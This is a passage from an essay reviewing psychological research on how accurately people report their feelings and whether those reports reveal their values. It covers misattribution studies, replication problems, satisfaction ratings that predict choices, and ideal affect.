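One-to-one matches between emotion words and bodily patterns are probably rare. In a study that Barrett and Westlin describe, Katie Hoemann and colleagues asked people about their feelings in daily life whenever sensors registered certain changes in their bodies. For every participant, the same bodily pattern went with several emotion words, and the same word went with several patterns.

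### Results that would favour one account

For the listener's purposes, the best evidence for basic emotion theory would be a bodily measure that worked on new people and situations, and that predicted behaviour better than reports did when the two disagreed. Suppose that, among people who denied being angry, those the measure classed as angry later complained to the chair more often than the others. The listener would have good reason to trust the measure over the denial. The program that Siegel and colleagues trained on bodily measurements fell far short of this, as it was right less than a third of the time.

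Evidence that concepts change the emotion and not merely its description would support Barrett's theory. *Constructing Emotion* reports an experiment in which researchers first got people thinking about fear, anger or something neutral, and then put them in either an unpleasant, activated state or a neutral one. Only people who had been thinking about fear took their unpleasant feelings as a sign that the world was threatening. The theory predicts this result, but thinking about fear might simply make the world seem more dangerous, without turning the feeling into fear.

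Teaching people a new concept might be a better test. In one study that van Heijst and colleagues cite, American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but not in the United States. Labels did not help them learn the categories, which counts against the importance of words, though not necessarily of concepts. The study was about learning, so a follow-up could test whether people who had learned a category began to react differently in situations where it applied. If only their descriptions of those situations changed, Byrnes's account would be the better one. If their bodily reactions and actions also changed a great deal, the innate part of his account would explain much less.

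## How accurately do people report their own feelings?

Whichever theory of emotion is right, researchers usually find out what people feel by asking them. Reisenzein and Junge (2024) give two reasons in *Measuring the intensity of emotions*. Self-reports can distinguish the kind and strength of feelings more finely than any measure of the body or behaviour. A person's own experience, which only she can access directly, is also the main test of whether she has an emotion.

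Reisenzein and Junge say that emotion researchers often object to the second reason when someone states it openly, but rely on it in practice. For instance, researchers test new bodily measures of emotion against people's reports.

### Being wrong about a feeling

There is no independent standard for what a person feels. Barrett therefore argues in *Feelings or Words?* (2004) that researchers can only rule out other explanations for the person's report, one at a time.

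Some parts of a report are easier to test than others. When the colleague says, "I was angry that the meeting started late," she is saying that she felt bad, that the feeling was anger and that the late start caused it. Nobody else can check how bad she felt, and whether it was anger depends partly on how she uses the word. But people have no special authority about what causes their feelings. Someone with a headache, for example, is the best judge of how much it hurts but can be wrong in thinking that wine caused it.

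Researchers can test claims about causes by changing something people don't mention, such as their mood, and checking whether their answers change. They can also compare what people say at the time with what they say later. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, similarly argues that asking people is the natural way to study well-being, since it consists by definition of their own evaluations of their lives, but that researchers still have to find out how well their questions work.

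### Momentary and remembered feelings

In a 2002 review, Robinson and Clore distinguish emotions, which belong to a particular moment and situation, from general beliefs about emotions. People can report a feeling directly while it lasts, and soon afterwards they can still remember details of the episode. As those details fade, they fill the gaps with beliefs about what usually causes feelings ("late meetings make people angry") and about themselves ("I'm not an angry person").

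If the listener asks his colleague a month later how she felt, she may work out how she must have felt from her general beliefs about herself, and sincerely report that as a memory. Robinson and Barrett (2009), in *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion*, call the influence of these beliefs "semantic infusion". They found evidence of it, linked to self-esteem, in three small studies with 69, 37 and 44 participants.

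*How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* (Keller, Yanagida and colleagues, 2025) compared momentary and general reports from 161 Swiss students over three school years. For ten school days each year, a device prompted the students once during each language or mathematics lesson to rate six emotions from 1 to 5 ("At the moment, I am angry"). After the ten days, they rated how they usually felt in each subject ("In German classes, I am usually angry"). The table gives the correlation between the two kinds of report, averaged over the three years, and the average ratings in the final year.

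| Emotion | Correlation | Average momentary rating | Average general rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | .42 | 2.55 | 2.67 |
| Anger | .49 | 1.96 | 2.35 |
| Pride | .52 | 2.12 | 2.47 |
| Anxiety | .54 | 1.62 | 1.63 |
| Shame | .39 | 1.51 | 1.66 |
| Boredom | .61 | 2.62 | 3.01 |

Students who described themselves as angrier in general tended to report more anger during lessons, but the correlation was .49, so one measure accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Students also described themselves as angrier, prouder and more bored in general than they had reported being during lessons.

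Faulty memory probably explains only part of the gap. A student could have had ten unusually calm days. Students may also take "usually angry" to mean how often they are angry and "angry at the moment" to mean how strongly, so a student who is mildly annoyed in every lesson could reasonably give a low momentary rating and a high general one. The researchers also used only one question for each general rating, which makes the ratings less reliable and lowers the correlations.

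People report their feelings more accurately when asked about a specific, recent period. Keller and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants rated their emotions right after reading each of three texts, then gave one overall rating after a fourth. The overall rating correlated with the earlier ratings at .70 for frustration or anger and .82 for boredom. So a listener will learn more about a colleague's feelings by asking about Tuesday's meeting on Tuesday than by asking whether late meetings make her angry.

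General reports might still be better evidence of values. Keller and colleagues also asked students how important each subject was to them regardless of grades. General enjoyment had a correlation of .60 with importance after the researchers removed what it shared with momentary enjoyment. Momentary enjoyment had a correlation of .01 with importance after they removed what it shared with general enjoyment. One explanation is that a student who thinks German matters remembers enjoying it more than she did. Another is that both questions asked students to describe themselves in general, and people try to give a consistent description. In either case, a report can be a good guide to what someone thinks is important even if it is a poor record of her feelings.

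### Granularity and alexithymia

Some people can say more than others about what they are feeling, even as they feel it. Researchers usually measure this ability, called emotional granularity, by asking someone to rate several emotions on many occasions and calculating how closely the ratings rise and fall together. In the made-up ratings below, on a scale from 0 to 6, two people report equal anger on five evenings but differ in how sad they say they are.

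| Evening | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (both people) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First person's sadness | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Second person's sadness | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The first person's anger and sadness have a correlation of .98. She seems to use both words to mean that she felt bad, so her granularity is low. The second person's correlation is 0, so you can't predict how sad he was from how angry he was. His reports of anger are more informative because he doesn't use the word for every bad evening. But five evenings are too few to be sure, and the first person may have had a week in which the same events made her both angry and sad.

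Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. Someone with severe alexithymia might leave a meeting with a tight stomach and no idea whether she is angry, anxious or hungry. The most common measure is the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate how far 20 statements apply to them, such as one about being confused over which emotion they are feeling. An obvious weakness is that people who have trouble observing their feelings must notice that trouble in order to report it. Some of them may never have realised that other people find it easier.

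If the colleague has alexithymia, her silence about the meeting is weak evidence that she didn't mind. The listener may learn more from what she does, such as whether she starts avoiding meetings run by that chair.

### Whether ratings reflect feelings or word meanings

Differences in granularity might come from vocabulary rather than feeling. Barrett gives the example of "tired", which can mean sleepy, worn out or fed up. If someone's ratings of "sad" and "nervous" always rise and fall together, she may feel both at once, or she may think the two words mean nearly the same thing.

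To separate these possibilities, Barrett ran three studies in which students did two tasks. They rated how similar pairs of emotion words were, which showed how much each student relied on valence and arousal to understand the words. They also reported their own feelings many times, which showed how much valence and arousal mattered in their reports. If the reports reflected only word meanings, the students who gave arousal the most weight in the words should also have given it the most weight in their reports, and likewise for valence.

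In the first study, 53 students rated their feelings three times a day for 60 days. In the second, palmtop computers prompted 118 students up to ten times a day for 28 days, and the students also rated their reactions to pictures. The third study, of 85 students, also tried to produce particular emotions in the laboratory. To make the students angry, for example, someone working for Barrett bumped into them in a corridor and insulted them.

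How much students relied on valence when they compared words was only weakly related to how much they relied on it when they reported feelings. The correlations were between .03 and .24 in the first two studies, none statistically significant, and .22 and .28 in the third. For arousal, they were .40 to .47 in the first study, about .36 in the second and just over .20 in the third. In all three studies, students on average relied more on arousal when they compared words, but more on valence when they reported feelings. That is hard to explain if the reports reflected only what the words meant to them.

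Barrett concludes that vocabulary influences the reports but doesn't determine them. The evidence for this is good for valence and weaker for arousal. In the second and third studies, students' emphasis on arousal in daily life correlated at just under .30 with their emphasis on it in the laboratory. Their understanding of the words predicted their reports about as well. Barrett also accepts that the studies can't show that feelings caused the variation that vocabulary doesn't explain, since people might be reporting their beliefs about what they feel.

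When the colleague says she felt bad, the listener has little reason to think she is just using words differently, but he should be less sure how agitated she was.

### Mistaken causes

People can also describe a feeling correctly but be wrong about its cause. Penn State's *Classical Theories of Emotion* describes one such error, misattribution of arousal, in which a person picks the wrong explanation for a change in her body. Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer made the idea famous with an experiment in 1962. They thought an emotion consists of bodily arousal and a belief about its cause, so people who were aroused without knowing why would look for an explanation in their surroundings.

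As *Understanding Emotions* describes, Schachter and Singer told 185 men that they were studying how a vitamin injection affected eyesight. The injection actually contained either adrenaline, which makes the heart pound, or a placebo. Only some of the men given adrenaline knew what effects to expect. Each man then spent time with an actor who acted euphoric or angry. Schachter and Singer expected men who couldn't explain their pounding hearts to take on the actor's emotion.

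The results of Schachter and Singer's 1962 experiment were much weaker than its fame suggests. According to a critical Replication Index blog post, *Schachter and Singer 1962 the experiment that never happened* (2019), Schachter himself wrote that men given adrenaline were only "somewhat" more euphoric or angry than those given a placebo, and that these differences were at best borderline statistically significant. In a 1962 follow-up, Schachter and Ladd Wheeler gave people adrenaline, a placebo or a sedative before a funny film. Observers rated the adrenaline group as slightly more amused than the placebo group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

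The two experiments from 1962 give little reason to think that people easily mistake one emotion for another when their hearts are pounding. The post examines only those experiments, so its conclusion that the theory "was never empirically supported" goes too far.

Moods are another possible source of error. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), Schwarz and Clore proposed that people judge their lives partly by how they feel at the moment, and can mistake a passing mood for a reaction to their lives. In the first experiment, 61 students described a recent happy or sad event in detail before judging how satisfied they were. In the second, a research assistant telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People reported being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, but only if the caller had not drawn their attention to the weather. Those who had been reminded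 of the rain could presumably blame it for their mood.

Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, explains why this result is hard to believe. The difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, larger than the gap of about 1.5 between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed. The participants were also split across six combinations of weather and instructions, with about 14 people in each group. An Australian survey with 90,000 observations and a study of a million Americans both found essentially no effect of weather on life satisfaction. The American study also looked at days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

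One objection is that the Australians had already answered many other questions and may have connected their mood with one of those. Simonsohn replies that the people in the original study had also been awake for hours, making other judgments, before they were phoned. Schwarz pointed out that his study was about mood, not weather, and that the large surveys did not measure mood. He is right, and Simonsohn accepts that the general theory may be true. The surveys show that ordinary weather hardly distorts what people say about their lives, but a serious argument at breakfast still might.

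Other evidence suggests that people's judgments about their whole lives are fairly robust. According to *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?*, people have quite stable ideas of how happy they are, and their answers seem somewhat resistant to whatever researchers have just made them think about. A feeling about this morning's meeting could be easier to distort, because the colleague has no ready answer and must decide on the spot whether the meeting or the argument upset her.

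### How replicable emotion research is

As with the weather study, larger studies have failed to reproduce some findings about awe. Graziosi, Chirico and colleagues (2026), in *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects*, tested earlier reports that awe makes people more generous, more satisfied with their lives and more inclined to believe in supernatural control. In their first study, with 625 participants, those who watched a film of mountain scenery rated their awe at 7.7 on an 11-point scale, compared with 5.0 after a comic film about animals and about 4.3 after an interview about architecture. But awe generally didn't have the effects reported earlier.

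Three of the six studies closely copied the original experiments, with at least 2.5 times as many participants. In one, 263 people read about either climbing the Eiffel Tower or visiting an unremarkable tower. The original study, with 105 people, found that those who read about the Eiffel Tower were more satisfied with their lives at that moment, but the new study did not find this. Self-reports of awe clearly changed with what people had just seen, although some participants may have guessed which feeling the film was meant to produce. The evidence for the earlier claims about how awe affects people's other judgments is much weaker.

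Soto and Schimmack (2024), in *Credibility of results in emotion science*, collected 65,970 statistical results from the field's two main specialist journals. About 70% were significant. From the strength of the significant results, they estimated that only about 30% would have been significant if researchers had published everything. The difference suggests that many nonsignificant results were never published.

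They also estimated how many of the significant results could be false positives, where the effect doesn't exist. Suppose researchers run 100 tests and 30 are significant. The number of false positives is highest if every real effect is detected. In that case, about 26 of the tests would be of real effects and 74 would be of effects that don't exist. Of those 74, 5%, or 3.7, would be significant by chance. So at most 3.7 of the 30 significant results, or about 12%, would be false. The figure is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 5% to about 30%.

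Soto and Schimmack predict that up to 65% of significant results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly with the same sample size. Since real replications are never exact, they expect about half to be significant again in practice. Many of the others would fail because the studies were too small to detect a real effect reliably. Soto and Schimmack recommend scepticism towards results that are only just significant, which would include the best of Schachter and Singer's comparisons between adrenaline and placebo.

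Pek and colleagues (2026) argue that this method, called z-curve, can give biased estimates, and advise against using it to evaluate research. Schimmack and Soto (2026) reply in *A Response to Pek et al.’s Commentary on Z-Curve* that the bias arises when researchers also hide their smaller significant effects, and that there is little evidence that they do. The exact percentages are therefore in doubt, but the selective publication is hard to deny. When Soto and Schimmack checked the main hypotheses in 241 articles by hand, 94% of the results were significant. To reach that rate honestly, researchers would have to test almost only true hypotheses and run studies large enough to detect almost every real effect.

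### Social rules and stereotypes

Display rules affect what people say as well as their facial expressions. In many workplaces, people can say they are "frustrated" or "concerned" but not furious, and a guest who disliked dinner still says it was lovely. People in different cultures also want to feel different emotions, which may influence which feelings they notice or mention.

A rule against complaining has the same effect as a reserved character. If it makes people less likely to report their feelings by the same factor, whatever they value, the reports they do make are just as informative. But the colleague's silence becomes almost uninformative. If the rule makes her a tenth as likely to report anger, her silence after a late start lowers the probability that she values punctuality only from 0.3 to about 0.29.

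Social rules that require a feeling make reports of that feeling weaker evidence of what a person values. Suppose everybody in an office is expected to be outraged by lateness, and an employee has a 0.6 chance of complaining about it if she values punctuality and a 0.5 chance if she doesn't. Her complaint would then raise the probability that she values punctuality only from 0.3 to 0.34.

People also tend to remember feelings that fit stereotypes of their gender, one of several known biases in emotion reports listed in *Don't Tell Us How Strong It Feels!* (Berkovich, Barch and colleagues, 2026). Robinson and Clore's account would predict this, because people can fill gaps in memory with beliefs about how women or men usually feel. A woman who was angry on Tuesday might remember feeling hurt instead by the following month.

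Asking people how they feel at the time reduces this problem, but they tend to rate their negative feelings higher in their first survey than in later ones. Anyone who relies on a single early report may therefore think things are worse than they are.

### Rating scales and unclear measures

Most studies ask people to rate their feelings on a numerical scale. Reisenzein and Junge list several problems with this. Scales with only a few points can't record small differences, and answers contain a lot of random error and can depend on the instructions and on what else people have just rated. Some people also avoid the ends of the scale, so two equally angry colleagues might choose 4 and 6 out of 7. But the tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests seems to have little effect on ratings of emotional intensity.

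People in different cultures also use rating scales differently. Students in Japan and China, for instance, tend to choose the middle of a scale more often than Americans do. Someone comparing average anger across these countries could mistake this habit for a difference in feeling, and then for a difference in values. Comparing each person's ratings with her own other ratings avoids much of this problem. If the colleague gives late meetings a 4 and never gives anything else more than a 2, her 4 is strong evidence that she feels more strongly about late meetings than about the other things she rated.

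Reisenzein and Junge recommend asking people to compare their feelings instead of rating them with numbers. People judge which of two things produced the stronger feeling and how the size of that difference compares with the differences between other pairs. A statistical model then estimates the intensities that best explain their judgments. The results are much more precise than ratings, but the method takes longer and would be hard to use in some situations, such as with a colleague who has just left a meeting.

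Berkovich and colleagues asked 191 people only whether pictures made them feel pleasant or unpleasant, then used a model to estimate from their choices and reaction times how efficiently they built up evidence for each answer. These estimates were mostly unrelated to the participants' scores on five questionnaires about mood and pleasure. The one clear exception was that people who reported more pleasure in things as they happened built up evidence for "unpleasant" less efficiently, with a correlation of −.26. Without an independent standard, it is hard to tell whether the model or the questionnaires were inaccurate, or whether they measured different things.

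The questions used to measure feelings are often poorly made. In Weidman, Steckler and Tracy, *The Jingle and Jangle of Emotion Assessment* (2017), a review of how researchers measure distinct momentary emotions, 69% of 356 uses of a measure came with no reference to earlier research or to a systematic process of development. The title refers to two old errors in psychology: assuming that scales with the same name measure the same thing, and that scales with different names measure different things. For example, one "anger" scale might ask whether people feel annoyed and irritable, and another whether they feel wronged. A high score on the second is much stronger evidence about a person's standards.

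Keller and colleagues asked only one question per emotion because a long questionnaire would have disrupted lessons and given the students' feelings time to fade. But with a single question, researchers can't tell whether someone has misunderstood the word for that emotion.

### Which errors do most damage

Some of these errors barely affect inferences about values. If the colleague's ratings are each off by about 8 points out of 100 at random, the average of nine ratings will typically be off by less than 3. Her habit of avoiding the ends of a scale does no harm if the listener compares her ratings only with each other.

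Choosing the wrong word misleads a listener more. If someone says she was "angry" that a meeting started late, but she was disappointed, the listener is still right that she cared about something to do with the late start. He may, however, wrongly conclude that she thinks the chair broke a rule, when she had only hoped for a longer discussion. An error of memory can mislead him even more, since she may not have felt much at the time. But if she has filled the gap in her memory with a true belief about herself, such as that she hates wasting other people's time, he could still reach the right conclusion about her values.

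Misidentifying the cause of a feeling is the most harmful error because it attaches a real feeling to the wrong object. If she was upset about an argument at breakfast and would have blamed whatever went wrong first, her report is no evidence that she values punctuality, and the probability that she does should stay at 0.3. A listener who believes her explanation will raise it to 0.56 and miss whatever the argument was about, which may matter to her far more. More reports won't help if they all have the same hidden cause.

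The best-known experiments on how people mistake the causes of their feelings are too weak to show how often this happens, so a listener can't discount such reports by a standard amount. If someone says she is angry that a meeting started late, the listener can ask what else was going on that day and see whether a late start still angers her when she has slept well and someone else is chairing.

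## Do reported feelings predict what people choose and hold important?

If the colleague minded the late start as much as she says, she should act on it, perhaps by asking for another time slot or finding reasons to miss the next meeting. Researchers have compared reported feelings with later choices for very large numbers of people. But a choice shows only a preference, and she could skip the meeting for reasons unrelated to punctuality. Other studies therefore compare people's reported feelings with what they say is important to them.

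### Leaving a job, a partner or a home

*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) uses surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia for 20 to 34 years. Participants regularly rated their satisfaction with their job, housing, health and partner (or, in Germany, family life), on a scale from 0 to 10 or a shorter one. Kaiser and Oswald checked who had changed jobs, moved house, separated or gone into hospital a year later.

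In all three countries, each extra point of satisfaction lowered the probability of leaving by a roughly similar amount. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that people who rated their job 6 out of 7 had only a 10% chance of quitting. The pattern held when Kaiser and Oswald compared each person only with herself in other years, so it can't be just because gloomy people give low ratings and also leave more often.

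They also compared the single rating with a set of facts about a person, including income, education, employment and number of children. The rating predicted better in 9 of 12 comparisons, but usually by very little. The model with the satisfaction rating explained 10.3% of the variation in job changes among Germans, and the model with the facts explained 9.0%. Both models also accounted for who the person was, their age and the year, so satisfaction alone explains less than 10.3%. The facts were better at predicting whether Australians moved house.

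The ratings clearly help predict what people will do, but they leave most of it unexplained. Only 1% to 2% of couples separated in a typical year, and even people who gave the lowest ratings usually stayed with their partners for another year. Some of them presumably had children or couldn't afford a second flat, and some may have thought divorce was wrong, which is itself a value.

A question such as "How satisfied are you with your housing?" also asks for a judgment, though Kaiser and Oswald call the answers feelings. Someone can be satisfied with her flat on a day when she feels miserable. Kaiser and Oswald's results are therefore better evidence about overall evaluations than about a report of being angry one morning.

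### When people would choose the less happy option

People might also choose something they expect to make them less happy. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 adults representative of the United States and 633 Cornell students. One scenario compared a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep with one that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only 6. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier life.

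Across all 13 scenarios, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. Most disagreements went in the same direction. The table shows some results for the Cornell students, leaving out those who expected to be equally happy either way.

| First option or second option | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more pay | 23% | 1% |
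| An interesting path or a practical career | 35% | 3% |
| A selective college or a sociable one | 3% | 22% |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 12% | 5% |
| A concert or a birthday | 15% | 7% |
| An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |

Benjamin and colleagues included the choice of fruit as a check on their method, since people have little reason to choose an apple except that they would enjoy it more. Happiness and choice diverged most often in the scenarios that resembled students' own important decisions, where a listener would most want to know what someone values.

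The students also said how each option would affect 11 other parts of their lives. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in their choices, the other 11 together explained 21%, and all 12 combined explained 41%. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor, but students also gave some weight to a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. Several of these look like values on Schwartz's list. For example, family happiness is close to benevolence, and status is close to power.

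People don't seem to give up happiness only for their values. In one scenario in the Denver survey, which offered a choice between a concert and a duty, 12% thought doing their duty would make them happier but would go to the concert anyway, while 7% thought the concert would make them happier but would do their duty. The students who would take the practical career might be following a value, their parents' wishes or a habit of picking whatever pays more. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that such choices aren't mistakes and that scientists have misunderstood what people want. Some of the choices may still be mistakes, but we can't tell which from the survey.

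### Where young doctors want to train

Those choices were hypothetical, but the same four economists studied a real choice in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). American medical students rank the hospital programmes where they would like to spend the next three to seven years, and a central system matches them with programmes. The system gives them almost no reason to rank dishonestly. Just after the deadline, 561 students told the researchers how they had ranked their top four programmes and how happy they expected to be at each. They also rated each programme on nine features, such as prestige, location and stress.

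Suppose two programmes are identical except that a student rates one 20 points higher for prestige on a 100-point scale. According to the researchers' model, there is a 62% chance that she ranks it higher, but only a 50% chance that she expects to be happier there, which means prestige made no difference to expected happiness. Whether a programme suited their partner also mattered more to students' choices than to their expected happiness, while their social life mattered less to their choices.

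The researchers then took pairs of programmes and checked how often a student preferred the one she had rated higher, leaving out ties. Students preferred the programme with higher expected happiness in 71% of pairs, and the one with higher expected life satisfaction in 77%. The best single question, which matched preferences in 80% of pairs, asked students to place their life at each programme on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. In the 2012 survey, too, predicted life satisfaction matched choices more closely than predicted happiness did. When asked for an overall judgment, people probably consider what they value as well as how they will feel.

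Expected stress and anxiety predicted students' choices only slightly better than chance, at 54% and 53%. Hearing a student say she dreads the stress of a surgical programme therefore barely helps predict whether she will rank it first.

These percentages are probably too high. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that a student who has just ranked a programme first may talk herself into expecting to be happy there. They also explain how expected happiness can predict most choices despite giving prestige the wrong weight. One programme is often better than another in most respects, so almost any measure will favour it. The measures disagree when a student must trade one good thing for another, such as friends nearby for a famous hospital. Those are the cases that reveal how she ranks her values, so overall agreement of 70% or 80% makes expected happiness look like better evidence about values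 than it is.

### Mistaken predictions

Both studies compared people's choices with the happiness they expected, and those expectations may also be wrong. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after a decision on tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected the decision to make a large difference. But among former assistant professors, those who had failed to get tenure were about as happy as those who had succeeded. The comparison is imperfect because the people who made the predictions were not the ones who had been through the decision. Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert avoided this weakness in 2003 by following the same students over time, after their university had assigned them to halls of residence by lottery. The students had overestimated how much the hall would affect their happiness.

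Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of this error comes from the questions researchers ask. People predict how they will feel about an event, but researchers later ask how they feel in general, when they may be thinking about something else. People predicted much better when both questions were about the event. Wilson and Gilbert disputed this argument, and the size of the error remains uncertain.

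When people mispredict how long a feeling will last, a listener can often still learn what they care about. If an assistant professor says she will be devastated to lose her job, she is probably right that she cares about it and wrong only about how long she will be unhappy. But her prediction is a poor guide to what will be good for her. Such predictions may also mislead her about her own values, if she takes a job because she expects it to make her happy and it doesn't.

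### Ninety seconds in cold water

People can also choose badly because of how they remember a feeling. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold water (14 °C) for 60 seconds. The students also did a longer trial with the other hand, which began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree but remained unpleasant. The students knew from the start that there would be three trials, and before the third the experimenter asked them which of the first two they would repeat.

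The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet 22 of the 32 students chose it. When Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without asking people to rate their discomfort during the trials, 24 of 37 chose the longer one. In the first experiment, 17 of the 21 students who had reported that the pain eased noticeably at the end chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

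Most students knew which trial had lasted longer. They chose the one they remembered as less uncomfortable, and their memory seems to have depended on the worst moment and the last one. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results on this pattern. The worst or best moment and the final moment together correlated at .58 with people's later evaluations, while the length of the experience had essentially no effect. However, the average feeling across the whole experience predicted the evaluations about as well, so people do not ignore the other moments.

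Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone who had just finished 60 seconds in the water would choose another 30 over a dry towel. If they're right, an observer who knew only what the students chose would badly misunderstand what they wanted. The students' reports during the trials were a better guide. So neither a choice nor a scowl can be the final test of whether someone's reported feelings were accurate.

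### Wanting without liking

A person can also feel strongly drawn to something that gives her little pleasure. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call the pull "wanting" and the pleasure "liking", and argue that the two depend on partly separate systems in the brain. Wanting in this sense is an urge, often set off by a sight or smell, rather than a considered wish.

Much of the evidence comes from rats. Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains, and the rats stopped eating and would have starved without help. But when the researchers put sugar in their mouths, the rats still licked their lips as normal rats do. Conversely, mice with extra dopamine work harder for a sweet reward without showing more signs of enjoying it. These studies infer pleasure from faces, which is risky with people, but the rats' reactions at least change in sensible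 ways. For example, when rats are short of salt, they show signs of pleasure at a salty taste that usually disgusts them.

Studies of people provide some similar evidence. In a small study, Marco Leyton and colleagues temporarily lowered dopamine in cocaine users, who then craved the drug less but found it no less euphoric. In a 2010 experiment, Ab Litt, Uzma Khan and Baba Shiv gave people a chance to win a prize. Those who failed to win were then willing to pay more for it, but were more likely to trade it away once they had it.

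A smoker may crave a cigarette, hardly enjoy it and wish he had never started. His craving is the better guide to what he will do next, but his regret is the better guide to what he values. The same distinction applies to the woman who was ashamed of envying her friend's promotion.

### Emotions when a value is at stake

*Emotions and concerns* describes two surveys about remembered situations and one study that asked people about their experiences during daily life. All three tested whether the kind of value at stake in a situation went with the kind of emotion people felt. When a situation was relevant to values focused on oneself, such as ambition and success, people felt more of the emotions that set a person apart from others, such as pride and anger. Values focused on other people, such as helping, went with emotions that connect people, such as closeness. None of these studies asked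 people directly about their values.

This is close to what the listener needs because it compares situations as well as people. If his colleague was angry, her own success or standing was somewhat more likely to have been at stake than her loyalty to the team. But pride and anger are linked to the same broad group of values in this study, so the emotion word narrows the possibilities only a little. Participants also judged for themselves which values were relevant, and someone who remembers being proud of an exam may infer from the pride that achievement was at stake.

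Comparisons between people are harder to interpret. In a 2007 study, Rob Nelissen and colleagues found correlations between how highly people ranked Schwartz's values and how often they had particular emotions. Temperament could explain some of this. An anxious person may be afraid more often and also rate security as more important, even if not every fear is about a threat to her security.

In *How to turn a hawk into a dove and vice versa*, the same team (Nelissen, Dijker and de Vries, 2007) tested how emotions and values combine to affect behaviour. They induced fear or guilt in people before a game in which each player decides how much to give the other without knowing what the other will give, and both do better if both give. Fear reduced cooperation only among people with a prosocial orientation, meaning that they generally cared about the other player's outcome as well as their own.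 Guilt increased cooperation only among people who generally put themselves first.

When guilt moves a player to make a generous offer against her usual priorities, an observer could easily conclude that she values generosity highly. However, prosocial players may already have been giving so much that guilt could hardly increase their offers, and selfish players so little that fear could hardly reduce theirs. In either case, someone trying to predict a player's behaviour would do better knowing both her feelings and her priorities.

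### The feelings people want to have

People also have views about which feelings are worth having. In *Desired emotions across cultures*, Tamir, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) asked 2,328 people, in eight samples from different parts of the world, which emotions they wanted to feel. People who valued benevolence and similar values highly wanted to feel more empathy and compassion. Those who cared more about power wanted more pride and anger. People who valued self-direction wanted more interest and excitement, and people who valued tradition wanted more calm and less fear.

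The links between values and wanted emotions did not depend on how often people felt those emotions. A person can value kindness and want to feel compassionate while spending most of the week irritated with her children. *Desired Emotions Across Cultures* also reports a preliminary study of 200 people that found some evidence that values influence which emotions people want, rather than only correlating with them.

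The psychologist Jeanne Tsai uses the term "ideal affect" for the feelings people want to have. In 2006 Tsai, Brian Knutson and Helene Fung compared European Americans, Asian Americans and Chinese people in Hong Kong. The two American groups wanted to feel excited more than the Hong Kong group did, and the two groups of Asian descent wanted to feel calm more than the European Americans did. The feelings people wanted were related more to culture, while the feelings they actually had were related more to temperament. People seem to learn some of these preferences early. Tsai and colleagues found that popular storybooks in the United States showed more excited expressions than those in Taiwan, and that European American preschoolers had a stronger preference for excited smiles than Taiwanese preschoolers did.

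Ideal affect, or how people want to feel, can also predict choices. In 2014 Tamara Sims, Tsai and colleagues asked people to choose between doctors who emphasised energy and excitement and doctors who emphasised calm. People tended to choose the doctor whose emphasis matched how they wanted to feel. How they usually felt did not predict their choice.

The feelings someone wants to have can be better evidence of her values than the feelings she has. Feelings often come from tiredness or temperament, while wanting a feeling requires some opinion about whether it is good to have. Suppose a colleague's report of anger has already raised the probability that she values punctuality from 0.3 to 0.56, and a listener asks whether she wishes she had let it go. Suppose also that 70% of angry people who value punctuality would stand by their anger, compared with 30% of those who don't. If she stands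 by it, the probability rises to 0.75. If she wishes she had let it go, it falls to about 0.36, slightly above the original 0.3.

Unpleasant feelings are especially informative about what people value. Almost everybody wants to be happy, so we learn very little about a particular person from that wish, but people usually need a reason to accept feeling bad. A widower may not want his grief to go away, because losing it would feel like caring less about his wife. A manager who has fired a friend might refuse to be talked out of her guilt, and an employee who reports fraud by her employer accepts months of fear. All three people would like their situation to be different, but given that situation, they would rather have the feeling than be someone who didn't.

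Tamir, Schwartz and colleagues found in *The secret to happiness* that people were happier when they more often felt the emotions they wanted to feel, even unpleasant ones such as hatred. The study had 2,324 participants from eight countries, so it may well have used nearly the same people as the study on values, and the two should not count as independent support.

People can want a feeling for reasons that have little to do with their values. *Desired emotional states*, a review of this research, explains that what people want to feel depends partly on what they expect the feeling to do for them. A debt collector might want to feel angry before a telephone call because anger makes him more persuasive, and be glad when it fades after the call. He wants the anger only because it helps him collect money, so to learn what he values, someone would have to ask what he wants the money for. Someone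 may also say she wants to feel compassion because it sounds better than admitting that she wants to be left alone.

### Two ratings from the same person

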